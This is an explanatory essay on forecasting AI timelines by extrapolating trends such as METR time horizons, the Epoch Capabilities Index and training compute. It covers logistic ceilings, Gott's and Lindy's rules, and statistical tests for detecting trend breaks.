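# Trend-based AI timelines and the problem of identifying a regime change

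## The trend argument for short timelines, and what would count as a regime change

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level, such as automating most remote work or automating AI research itself. These forecasts vary widely. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) contrasted Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, who thought AI might surpass almost everyone at almost everything in two or three years, with the economist William Nordhaus, who allowed more than a century. Erdil's own median for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years. Concern about short timelines has since grown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as expecting an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems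 improve AI systems, in 2027 after all. The article reported that people who fear such extreme risks generally expect them in a few years, but that many of their premises remain hotly contested.

Many arguments for short timelines have the same form. A forecaster measures how fast AI has been improving, assumes that the pace will continue, and calculates when AI will reach a level that matters. If the pace speeds up or slows down, that date becomes earlier or later, and the forecaster may not find out for some time.

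### From a series to a date

The argument runs as follows.

1. Choose a series: a quantity that rises as AI improves and that someone has measured for several years.
2. Plot it on a logarithmic scale, where equal vertical distances stand for equal multiples. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals then makes a straight line.
3. Fit a line to the points. Its slope gives the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double.
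4. Choose the level at which AI would have the effect in question.
5. Extend the line to that level and read off the date.

In symbols, a quantity that stands at h₀ on date t₀ and doubles every d months reaches the level L at

T = t₀ + d · log₂(L / h₀).

The logarithm counts the doublings still to go.

Erdil's first objection to short timelines is that the choice of trend to extrapolate can by itself decide the answer. Extrapolating labour's share of the US economy would give a timeline of a century or longer. If the revenue of the chip maker NVIDIA is extrapolated exponentially, it reaches about $20 trillion a year in seven or eight years, which is Erdil's rough figure for the world's wage bill for remote work. But from early 2023 until he wrote in April 2025, that revenue had grown by a roughly constant amount each quarter, and a linear extrapolation of the same data would take centuries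 to reach that figure.

### What the main series measure

Most of the debate since 2025 has been about capability rather than revenue, especially the time horizon, which is measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

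Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, from one-second multiple-choice questions to projects of 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length t of each task. The researchers then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted

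p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the model's horizon. The parameter β sets how sharply success falls off on longer tasks. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, one of 110 minutes. A straight line through the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The unit has its faults: Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

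The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, draws on a broader range of tests. It combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, since early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by using the overlaps: where the same models have scores on two benchmarks, the scores show which benchmark is harder. Their equation closely resembles METR's,

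score = σ(α(C − D)),

with C for the model's capability, D for the benchmark's difficulty and α for how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. The fit estimates all three from scores alone. Dates and compute play no part in it, so when frontier models line up along a straight line over time, the method has not put the line there.

The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to them. A slope in points per year therefore means nothing by itself, though a slope twice as steep as last year's does indicate faster progress. Forecasters plot the ECI on a linear scale because a fixed number of points corresponds roughly to a fixed multiple of the time horizon. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives about five points per doubling of the time horizon when the index launched.

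The third series measures an input, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. When developers do not publish this figure, researchers estimate it from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and wrote this as C = k log F + b. Here C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability rises for each unit increase in log F, and b rises as algorithms improve. Compute is therefore one cause of the capability trend, and people who expect the trend to bend often begin their argument with compute.

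### A worked date

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about one hour. In a later revision with 228 tasks, METR puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes, with an interval from 32 to 106. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, or 167 hours, as the level that matters. They reasoned that a new employee begins to cover their own cost after about that long, and that an AI able to do month-long tasks could write large applications or make new scientific discoveries.

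Going from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks (167 working hours) takes 7.4 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, the trend reaches one-month tasks after 52 months, in mid-2029, which is also the central estimate of Kwa and colleagues. If each takes four months, it reaches them after 30 months, in autumn 2027.

The forecast date is more sensitive to a small change in the doubling time than to one in any other input. An error in the starting horizon, or in the level of the trend, adds or removes a fixed number of doublings. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI can do 80% of the time what it could do half the time about two doublings earlier, so requiring 80% reliability adds 14 months if the doubling time is seven months. If METR's measurements are wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by 3.3 doublings, or 23 months. Shortening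 the doubling time from seven months to four moves it by nearly as much.

The slope also depends on when the fit begins. METR's revised estimates give a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. From a time horizon of one hour in March 2025, these rates would reach one-month tasks in early 2029, in November 2027 and around the end of 2026, respectively. The forecast therefore shifts by more than two years depending on whether progress sped up in 2024.

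Kwa and colleagues put an 80% interval of about two years around their central date. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, the noise between runs and the small number of models, but not for any future change in the trend. They attribute most of their uncertainty to the possibility of such a change and to doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work.

These dates illustrate the method, and neither is a current forecast. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. A trend starting at one hour in March 2025 would have reached 3 hours by then at the slower pace and almost 7 at the faster one. The interval around METR's estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the estimate is strong evidence against the slower trend but very little against the faster one. METR has since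 marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing tasks. The title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that they "are getting harder to measure".

### Breaks, jumps and ceilings

A trend break is a lasting change in the slope of a series, and the breakpoint is the date when the slope changes. In the worked example, a switch from seven-month to four-month doublings in March 2025 puts the projected date in autumn 2027. Making the switch a year later moves the projected date to early 2028, because that year produces fewer than two doublings instead of three.

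A level jump is a one-off rise, after which the old slope resumes. If a level jump quadruples the time horizon, the forecast date moves two doublings earlier, which is 14 months at the old pace. When the model responsible is released, a level jump looks the same as a trend break because either would appear as one point above the line, so telling them apart requires results from later models.

Growth can also flatten towards a ceiling. The usual model is a logistic curve, which starts out nearly exponential and then levels off. If the ceiling lies below 167 hours, growth will never reach that level, however well the trend line fitted the earlier data. Sometimes the ceiling is a limit of the test rather than of the models, as when benchmark scores approach 100%.

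A regime change is a change in the process that drives growth, and it may not show in the trend data. Ho and colleagues fitted a relation in which capability rose by about 0.55 of their units a year, with better algorithms supplying roughly 0.3 (range 0.1 to 0.5) and extra compute the rest. If the contribution from compute halved and the contribution from algorithms rose by the same amount, the trend would continue at the same rate, but a forecast based on the supply of chips would be right only by luck. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suspects that something like this has already happened. He attributes much of the progress in the months before May 2026 to tools around the models, such as code interpreters and verification, and less to larger models. METR's graph cannot settle the matter because it shows the length of the tasks that models can complete,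 not what made them able to complete those tasks.

It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and take a steeper trend for a new kind of growth. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating by itself. If the slope doubles and stays at its new value, that is a trend break, and every future milestone on the trend arrives sooner. But an intelligence explosion requires each gain in capability to yield enough extra research to make the next gain come sooner, even with compute fixed. On the evidence of late 2026, Davidson updated strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards an explosion.

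The trend could break in either direction. Growth in compute may slow because it requires money, chips and electricity, all of which can run short. AI can also speed up the research that produces better AI. Kwa and colleagues expected slower compute growth to flatten the trend, and expected both automated research and training models to act as agents to steepen it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since estimated, very roughly, that progress inside the company was running at twice its earlier pace. Both forces can operate at once, in which case the slope shows only their net effect.

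### Why people extrapolate, and what the line leaves out

The best argument for extrapolating a trend is that doing so has outperformed people's hunches. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, extrapolated the growth in the number of components on a chip, and his law held for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* In AI, Ajeya Cotra, an experienced forecaster who now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 in mid-January, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. A month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

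A time horizon of five hours in late November 2025 grows to about 18 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubles every seven months, as in the long-run trend, and to about 48 hours if it doubles every four months. The long-run figure is even lower than the 24 hours that Cotra came to think was too low. Extrapolation would therefore have done better than intuition here only for someone who had already decided that the slope had changed.

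Critics object that a trend line doesn't explain what drives the trend, and Ho and colleagues call their own forecast naive for this reason. Identifying the conditions under which the trend would end requires an explanation, such as the one in *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post takes the fast slope since 2024 as a sign of short timelines, with a median of three years, but predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. That prediction may be wrong, but it gives observers something to watch besides the trend itself, namely reinforcement learning's share of compute spending.

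Defenders of extrapolation can fairly reply that developers changed how they built and trained models several times between 2019 and 2025, while growth in the time horizon stayed close to exponential. A trend that continues after several of its causes have ended probably does not depend on any single one. But the existing data cannot show how large a change the trend could withstand.

Anyone who uses a trend to date the arrival of some capability has to ask whether the trend has already broken, when it broke, and when it will break next. To answer the first question, a forecaster can test whether a bent line fits the existing data better than a straight one, by more than chance would produce. Dating the break from the same data is harder, because points near the bend fit either slope almost equally well. Predicting the next break requires evidence about causes, or about how often similar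 trends have broken before, because no point on the chart bears on it directly. A forecaster can be sure that progress sped up, be unsure by half a year when it did, and have no idea whether the new pace will last until 2028. Confidence that the trend has broken can even weaken a prediction of when it will break next, since a slope that has changed once is a poorer guide to the next three years than one that never has.

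## Theory: why a growth curve does not show its own turning point

The algebra of the logistic curve explains why forecasters learn so little about a ceiling until growth is well on the way to it. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, start from the equation

y′ = k · (1 − y/L) · y.

Here y is the growing quantity, y′ its speed of growth, k its growth rate at the start and L the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is exponential. As y nears L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The solution is

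y = E / (1 + E/L),

where E is the exponential that y followed at the beginning, continued as if there were no ceiling. A line of rearrangement gives

y / E = 1 − y/L.

The curve therefore falls short of its exponential by the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At a hundredth of the ceiling it is 1% short, and at a tenth it is 10% short. At half the ceiling, the exponential is twice as high as the curve. This midpoint is the turning point, where the quantity gains the most per month. Three of the exponential's doubling times later, the exponential is nine times as high as the curve.

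With a doubling time of seven months, a time horizon takes about 22 months to grow from a tenth of its ceiling to the midpoint. Over that period, its shortfall from the exponential grows from 10% to 50%. METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran from about half the central estimate to almost twice it, so an error of a factor of two is realistic. With errors that large, no single measurement taken before the midpoint can distinguish the logistic curve from the exponential.

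Several measurements together do better, but the improvement is limited because the forecaster has to estimate the original exponential from the same points. A slightly slower exponential accounts for most of the shortfall. Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve with an initial doubling time of seven months. Someone measures it perfectly every seven months, nine times in all, the last time exactly at the midpoint, when the true growth rate has fallen to half its original value. The best straight line on a logarithmic scale has a doubling time of 7.8 months. The last point lies 20% below that line, and the other eight lie within 14% of it.

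### Ceilings a hundredfold apart

Suppose that in March 2025 one forecaster believed AI would never get beyond ten-hour tasks, while another put the limit at 1,000 hours. Early on, both forecasters' curves follow the same exponential, which doubles every seven months and passes one hour in March 2025. In that month, the curve with the ten-hour limit is at 55 minutes and the curve with the 1,000-hour limit is at 60. METR's measurement fits both because its uncertainty interval is wide.

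On the curve with a ceiling of ten hours, AI never manages a month-long task, but on the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours it manages one less than two months later than on the pure exponential. The two curves differ by a factor of two only after almost two years, when the lower one has reached its midpoint.

The ten-hour ceiling became hard to defend only when later models reached it. Early data generally give a lower bound on a ceiling but no upper bound. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) describes an attempt to estimate the maximum size of simulated spheroids, which are small balls of cells, from 22 observations in the first five days of growth. The observations established only that the maximum was larger than any size observed so far. Even with data that run into the middle of the curve, *Parameter estimation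 and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an "extremely wide" confidence region for the ceiling.

The formula in *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) shows that a logistic curve approaches an exponential as its ceiling rises. A forecaster who finds no sign of a ceiling has therefore ruled out only the low ones, and anyone who still believes in a ceiling can suppose that it is higher.

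Even without noise, three exact values would determine a logistic curve only if growth slows in exactly the logistic way, and there is rarely a reason to assume that. Sandberg and colleagues replace the factor (1 − y/L) in the logistic equation with one that stays at 1 until y reaches half the ceiling and then falls in a straight line to zero. Growth is then purely exponential up to half the ceiling. Curves that differ only in their ceilings are identical until one of them reaches half its ceiling, and even infinitely many perfect measurements before that point could not distinguish them. They also give a less artificial example, a simulated epidemic in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%, each with its own level of immunity and incubation period. Two versions with different values for these produced the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverged strongly, so a forecaster with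 only the first 18 days of data would have had to make the same forecast for both.

Fitting a logistic curve to data from before the turning point still produces estimates of the ceiling and the turning date, but Sandberg and colleagues found that both are biased. When they repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it grew, the estimated turning point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real one arrived, and the estimated ceiling tended towards about twice the current level. They advise treating both estimates as lower bounds. An estimate that AI progress is turning about now is therefore weak evidence that it is, because the method tends to give that result even when the turn is far off.

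### Growth from a stack of technologies

AI has not depended on a single technology, and a succession of S-curves can keep growth going long after the first has flattened. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, prove a theorem about this case. They treat overall capability as the product of k component technologies, each following its own logistic curve:

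f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα).

Here x is time and σ is the S-shaped function used earlier, with a ceiling of 1. The components pass their midpoints at intervals of α, which must be at least 2 in the theorem's units.

The proof rests on a simple observation. Well before its midpoint each factor grows like eˣ, and well after it the factor is flat. Until x = 0 all k factors are growing, so their product grows like e to the power kx, and Ge and colleagues show that it stays within a factor of five of that exponential. Each time a component matures, the growth rate drops by one unit. Between the first midpoint and the last, f is roughly

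exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²),

which means that the growth rate declines steadily from about k towards zero. Past the last midpoint, f lies between a quarter and 1, so at most a fourfold gain remains.

With ten components, the first to mature lengthens the doubling time by only 11%, too little to notice in noisy data. The ninth makes the doubling time twice what it was just before, and the tenth ends growth. Ge and colleagues describe the result as exponential progress, with a shrinking base, that continues until the last component matures and then levels off.

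The theorem in this bare form cannot describe METR's series, however. On a logarithmic scale each factor can only bend downwards, so the product can only slow down, whereas METR's doubling times became shorter after 2024. The model that Ge and colleagues actually fitted to METR's data, with results that made a plateau look plausible, differs in one important respect. It splits the time horizon into the ability of the base model and the contribution of reasoning, meaning training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first such model in September 2024. The formula is

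horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning),

where γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. The added 1 allows progress to speed up. Before reasoning exists, the bracket equals 1 and changes nothing. When reasoning takes off, the bracket grows and the trend steepens, and when reasoning matures the extra growth ends.

For the same reason, no analysis of past time horizons can count the technologies still to come. A technology that will eventually multiply the time horizon by 100 adds only 10% when it is a thousandth of the way to maturity, and nothing before it is invented. Counting the technologies already at work is almost as hard, because three young technologies that each grow at rate 1 produce the same total growth as one that grows at rate 3. The two cases differ only once a technology matures, when growth drops by a third in the first case and stops in the second.

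A steady supply of new technologies would produce a straight line for as long as it lasted. If each technology multiplied the time horizon by eight over 21 months and was then replaced by the next, an observer would see a doubling time of seven months throughout. The last technology would look like all the others until no successor appeared. Ge and colleagues read METR's extrapolation as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep arriving. They grant that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, and they leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another is due. Their own model also depends on an assumption, that the components multiply rather than add, which they say needs much more work to validate.

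### Early, late or just before an acceleration

Growth may also be about to speed up. Suppose that better AI speeds up AI research, so that the growth rate rises with the time horizon:

y′ = k · (1 + y/A) · y,

where A is the level at which the growth rate has doubled. This is the logistic equation with the minus sign changed to a plus, and the solution changes in the same way:

y / E = 1 + y/A.

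In this case, the quantity exceeds its exponential by exactly the fraction of A it has reached. An approaching explosion is as hard to see as an approaching ceiling because in both cases the early deviation from the exponential is small.

METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Suppose the underlying exponential doubles every four months. One forecaster thinks AI is late in its growth, with a ceiling at one month of work, or 167 hours. Another thinks AI is early in its growth, with no ceiling nearby. A third expects growth to accelerate, so that its rate will have doubled by the time AI can do a month of work.

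| Belief | Time horizon in February 2026 | Time horizon in February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Late: ceiling at 167 hours | 11.2 hours | 61 hours |
| Early: no ceiling in sight | 12.0 hours | 96 hours |
| Before an acceleration: growth rate doubles by 167 hours | 12.9 hours | 226 hours |

METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If its errors are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, a reading of 12 hours raises the odds of the middle curve against either of the others by about 1%. Measurements of earlier models add almost no evidence, because the three curves are even closer together at earlier dates. Someone who thought a ceiling was twice as likely as an acceleration before seeing the data should think almost exactly the same afterwards.

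Long-lived trends in other fields posed the same problem. Moore's law was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic chart in both its second decade and its fourth, and engineers could not tell from the slope in either decade how much longer the trend would last. By the fourth decade they had a longer line, and some forecasters treat that length as evidence of how long a trend will last.

### Predicting a trend's remaining life from its age

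The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but argues that it need not flatten at the moment someone is analysing it. He mentions forecasts of solar power and birth rates that predicted a levelling-off too early. He argues that someone who understands what drives a trend should predict from that understanding, and that anyone else should fall back on Lindy's law, which holds that a thing will probably last about as long again as it has already lasted.

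Alexander's example is a geyser with a sign showing the time since its last eruption. Even a visitor who knows nothing about geysers would think an eruption in the next hour quite likely if the sign reads ten minutes, but an astonishing coincidence if it reads 100,000 years. Applying the same reasoning to AI, Alexander dates the current era of progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. His default guess is therefore that the trend will last another seven years, with a 22% chance that it will end within two.

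The rule behind this figure usually goes by the name of the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who set it out in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Let a be the present age of something and T its total life. If the observer arrives at a random moment in that life, the fraction a/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The thing ends within x more years if T is less than a + x, which is the same as saying that a/T is greater than a/(a + x). The probability is therefore

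1 − a/(a + x) = x/(a + x).

Under Gott's method, a seven-year-old trend has a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within the next two years. Gott thought of the method in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He gave the wall a 50% chance of lasting at least another two years and eight months but at most another 24 years, and it fell 20 years later.

The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander says that people choose 2019 somewhat arbitrarily and that AI has been improving dramatically since at least 2017. His follow-up post, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists other landmarks, including modern deep learning in 2010, chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Another common choice is 2012, when a deep-learning system won a major image-recognition contest. Anyone who thinks the recent acceleration at Anthropic began a new trend could start from October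 2025.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| 2022 | 4 years | 33% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% |
| October 2025 | 14 months | 63% |

Alexander's version measures a trend's age from its last change, but forecasters disagree about whether and when the trend has changed. If progress sped up in October 2025 and a forecaster missed it, the forecaster will use an age of seven years instead of the correct 14 months, and will put the chance of another change at about a third of what the rule gives for the correct age.

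The rule also gives little support to forecasts based on the steepest recent slope. In the worked example, the seven-month trend was about six years old in March 2025 and had to last another 52 months to reach month-long tasks. The rule gives a 42% chance that it would end first. The faster slope since the start of 2024 needed only 30 more months, but it was little more than a year old, so the rule gives a 68% chance that it would end first. The rule counts any change of shape as an end, so the end could be an explosion as well as a plateau.

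### Which version of the rule, and when it applies

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, works out the mathematics that Alexander leaves vague. Lindy's law has two incompatible forms, one in which the median remaining life always equals the present age and one in which the average does. Gott's rule is the median form, in which something of present age a has a chance a/t of surviving to age t. The average remaining life is then infinite, because the chance of a very long life shrinks too slowly. For a seven-year-old trend, the average is 19 years if one counts only the next 100 years, and 35 if one counts the next 1,000. Alexander says that a process will continue "on average" as long again, but his 22% comes from the median form, which has no finite average.

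In the average form, the chance of surviving to age t is (a/t)², and the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years rises from 22% to 40%. Ord also describes a mechanism proposed by the writer Nassim Taleb, in which a thing's robustness varies randomly until it falls below a threshold. Under this mechanism, the median remaining life is three times the current age, and the chance that the trend ends within two years falls to 12%. Even a forecaster who is certain of the starting date can therefore get 12%, 22% or 40%, depending on an assumption that nobody has tested for AI trends.

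Alexander assumes a Pareto distribution, the family to which all these formulas belong, and says he doesn't know what that means in the case of AI. One possible meaning comes from Ord's analysis. Suppose a trend has the same unknown chance of ending every year. Each year that the trend survives is evidence against a high risk, so the observer's estimate of the risk falls, even though the risk itself hasn't changed. If every level of risk from zero up to some maximum seemed equally plausible at first, the result approaches Gott's rule.

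The derivation also shows where the rule fails. If the risk is known to exceed some minimum, the advantage of age eventually fades. If the risk grows exponentially with age, as it does for people later in life, the advantage disappears. An AI trend may well face this kind of exponentially growing risk, since it has depended on exponentially growing compute, which approaches the limit of any fixed supply of money, chips or electricity at an increasing rate.

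*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) raises a more basic objection. Learning a thing's age rules out any total lifespan shorter than that age but leaves the relative odds of all longer ones unchanged. A forecast should therefore depend on what the observer already believed about how long such things last. Gott's rule follows only if the observer had no prior reason to favor any time scale. Applied to a woman celebrating her 50th birthday, it gives her an even chance of passing 100 and a one-in-three chance of passing 150. Those odds are implausible because we know roughly how long people live. Forecasters know much less about AI trends, but they do know something about how long chip factories take to build and how fast budgets can grow.

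In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Monton and Kierland say they think this reading of Gott is uncharitable, because he offered the rule for cases without other information about longevity. They defend a weaker claim, that in many circumstances the older something is, the longer it is likely to last. They too use geysers as an example, and point out that anyone would be amazed to arrive at a geyser just as it stopped after millions of years. Most of Caves's examples don't refute the weaker claim, but that claim doesn't yield the 22% figure.

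The rule also depends on observing something at a random moment. Gott himself warned against applying it to a marriage one minute after the vows, because the guests came to see its beginning. Similarly, people look at AI trends when a new model has surprised them, so they are more likely to catch a trend soon after a break. A short age is then weak evidence of a short future, and the 63% in the last row of the table is probably too high.

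Gott's successes do not settle the dispute. He applied his 95% interval to the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared, and the 42 that had closed by 2016 all fell within it. The interval also held for 94% of the 313 world leaders then in power. But it puts the remaining life anywhere from one thirty-ninth of the present age to 39 times it, so a seven-year-old trend could last another two months or another 273 years. Ord also shows that if one guesses throughout a thing's life that its remaining life equals its present age, the guesses will be too high as often as too low, whatever kind of thing it is. This holds even for human lifespans, where the individual guesses are terrible.

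### What a sceptic owes in reply

Alexander uses the rule mainly to shift the burden of argument to sceptics. He asks those who treat AI as a black box why they do not expect the trend to continue for about as long as it already has. Those who claim to understand AI better should, in his view, produce a model with figures for data centre growth and the pace of algorithmic progress, and explain where existing models go wrong.

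This is a fair reply to someone who predicts an early plateau merely because all exponentials end. It is less effective against someone who says only that the trend might break soon. Alexander's figures imply a chance of more than one in five that it will break within two years, and a later starting date raises that chance to one in two. A forecaster who trusts the four-month slope over the seven-month one also needs a causal account of why the faster pace will last, because the black-box rule favours the older trend.

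Knowing part of what drives growth helps in estimating where it will stop, but not as much as one would like. In 500 trials, Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, all before its turning point, and estimated the ceiling from them. The estimates averaged 0.88 with the growth rate unknown and 1.04 with the true rate supplied. Knowing the rate removed most of the bias but raised the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.14 to 0.19. Knowledge about the ceiling itself is the most useful. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, and that limit is known before the first case. A sceptic about AI would need a similar limit and a reason to think that researchers cannot find a way around it.

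## Statistical tests and simulations: how soon a break can be detected

Economists and climate scientists have worked for decades on tests for a break in a trend. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) lists testing for a break at an unknown date and estimating that date as separate innovations.

### Testing a date chosen in advance

The oldest of the standard methods is the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow. It has four steps.

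1. Fit one straight line to all N measurements and add up the squared distances between the points and the line. Call the sum S₀.
2. Split the data at the suspected date, fit a separate line to each part and add up the squared distances again. Call this sum S₁.
3. Calculate F = ((S₀ − S₁)/k) / (S₁/(N − 2k)), where k is the number of parameters that may change. For a straight line k is 2, the level and the slope.
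4. Compare F with the value that it would exceed only 5% of the time if there were no break.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. It assumes that the noise is equally large before and after the date and that measurement errors are independent. With k = 2, a jump in level can produce a significant result as easily as a change in slope, so anyone interested in the pace of progress has to test the slope separately.

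The break date also has to be chosen without looking at the data. A forecaster could choose September 2024, for example, because OpenAI released the first reasoning model that month. Choosing a date because the chart seems to bend there makes a false positive more likely, since that is where random variation looks most like a break.

### Searching for the date

When the date of a possible break isn't known in advance, the usual remedy is to calculate F for every permitted date and keep the largest value. Richard Quandt suggested this search in 1960, and in 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how large the maximum tends to be when there is no break. The largest of many noisy numbers is usually bigger than any one of them chosen beforehand, so the threshold for detecting a break has to be higher. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, gives 12.16 as the 1% critical value for a search over one parameter;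 for a date fixed in advance, the value is 6.63. The estimated change therefore has to be about 3.5 standard errors (the typical size of an estimate's error) instead of 2.6.

Those critical values assume explanatory variables that behave the same way throughout the sample. The calendar date does not, because it only increases, so a test for a bend in a trend needs its own critical values. Small samples cause a further problem. Hansen tested a seven-parameter model of US economic growth on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011 and got a maximum test statistic of 27, with a nominal p-value of 0.008. When he simulated the test on similar data without a break, the p-value rose to 0.106, which is no longer significant. He had about 200 observations, far more than the number of models that have ever advanced the AI frontier.

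Persistent deviations from the trend are even more misleading. If each model builds on the last, a lucky improvement carries over to all its successors. Errors then accumulate instead of cancelling, and a run of luck looks like a steeper slope. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, describe tests for a change of slope that, unlike a plain search for a break, remain valid whether deviations fade or persist.

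### Why the latest data are the hardest

A search for a break cannot consider every date, because a line through the last two points would fit them perfectly. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) describes the standard solution, called trimming, which requires every segment to contain a minimum share of the data. Hansen recommends leaving out the first and last 15%. With eight frontier models a year for four years, the search cannot place a break in roughly the last seven months. Hansen notes that the test has little power against breaks near the end of the sample, the period that matters most for forecasting.

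Andrews later designed a test for this case. It measures how far the last few observations stray from the line and compares that with every earlier run of the same length. The test can work with only a few observations after the break, but it needs a long record before it. Ten earlier models contain only eight runs of three, so even if three new models strayed further than all eight, chance alone would produce that result about one time in nine.

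### Several breaks, or a different curve

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks, which matters because a temporary spurt has two breaks and a test for only one can miss both. Their method finds the set of dates that leaves the smallest total of squared distances, then tests whether one more break would reduce that total by more than chance would. A common shortcut is to find the largest break first and then search the data on each side of it. This works in many settings, but Casini and Perron cite a proof that it can fail when the breaks are in a linear trend.

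Another approach is to fit lines with zero, one or two bends and choose among them with an information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. The most common is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = N · ln(S/N) + p · ln N,

where S is the sum of squared distances and p the number of parameters, and the lowest score wins. With 32 models, a bend that adds a date and a second slope has to reduce S by about a fifth to pay for itself. The criterion can also compare curves of quite different shapes (Epoch AI has compared eight for its index), but it only ranks the candidates on offer. In simulations that Casini and Perron report, successive tests estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria did, though they sometimes stopped too early.

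### Running monitors and Bayesian models

The methods so far test a finished sample. A forecaster who checks a trend every month also has the problem of repeated testing. Eight independent tests a year, each with a 5% false positive rate, would produce at least one false alarm in 34% of years. Successive tests on a growing series share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Conclusions can also reverse as the data change. In *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, conclusions about a slowdown since 1990 varied considerably from year to year as statisticians revised old figures and added new ones.

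CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method made for continuous monitoring. For each new model, let z be its height above the old line, measured in units of the noise. A running total C then changes by the rule

C → max(0, C + z − 0.5),

and the monitor raises an alarm when C passes 4. Small deviations disappear, while a series of moderate ones adds up. Suppose an index rises 14 points a year, with noise of 2.5 points and eight frontier models a year. If the slope doubles, the total passes 4 at the fourth model, after about six months. Without a break, a false alarm comes only about once in 335 measurements, or 42 years.

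The monitor performs this well only if the forecaster knows the old trend line exactly. If the forecaster's estimate of the old slope is two points a year too low, the monitor raises a false alarm within 21 months, even with noiseless data. Two years of data at these settings leave a standard error of about one point a year in the slope, so a two-point error is quite possible. A five-point jump in level also triggers the alarm, at the third model. Casini and Perron warn more generally about CUSUM and other tests that do not model the break explicitly. Some of these tests become less likely to detect a break as it gets larger, because a large break inflates their estimate of the noise.

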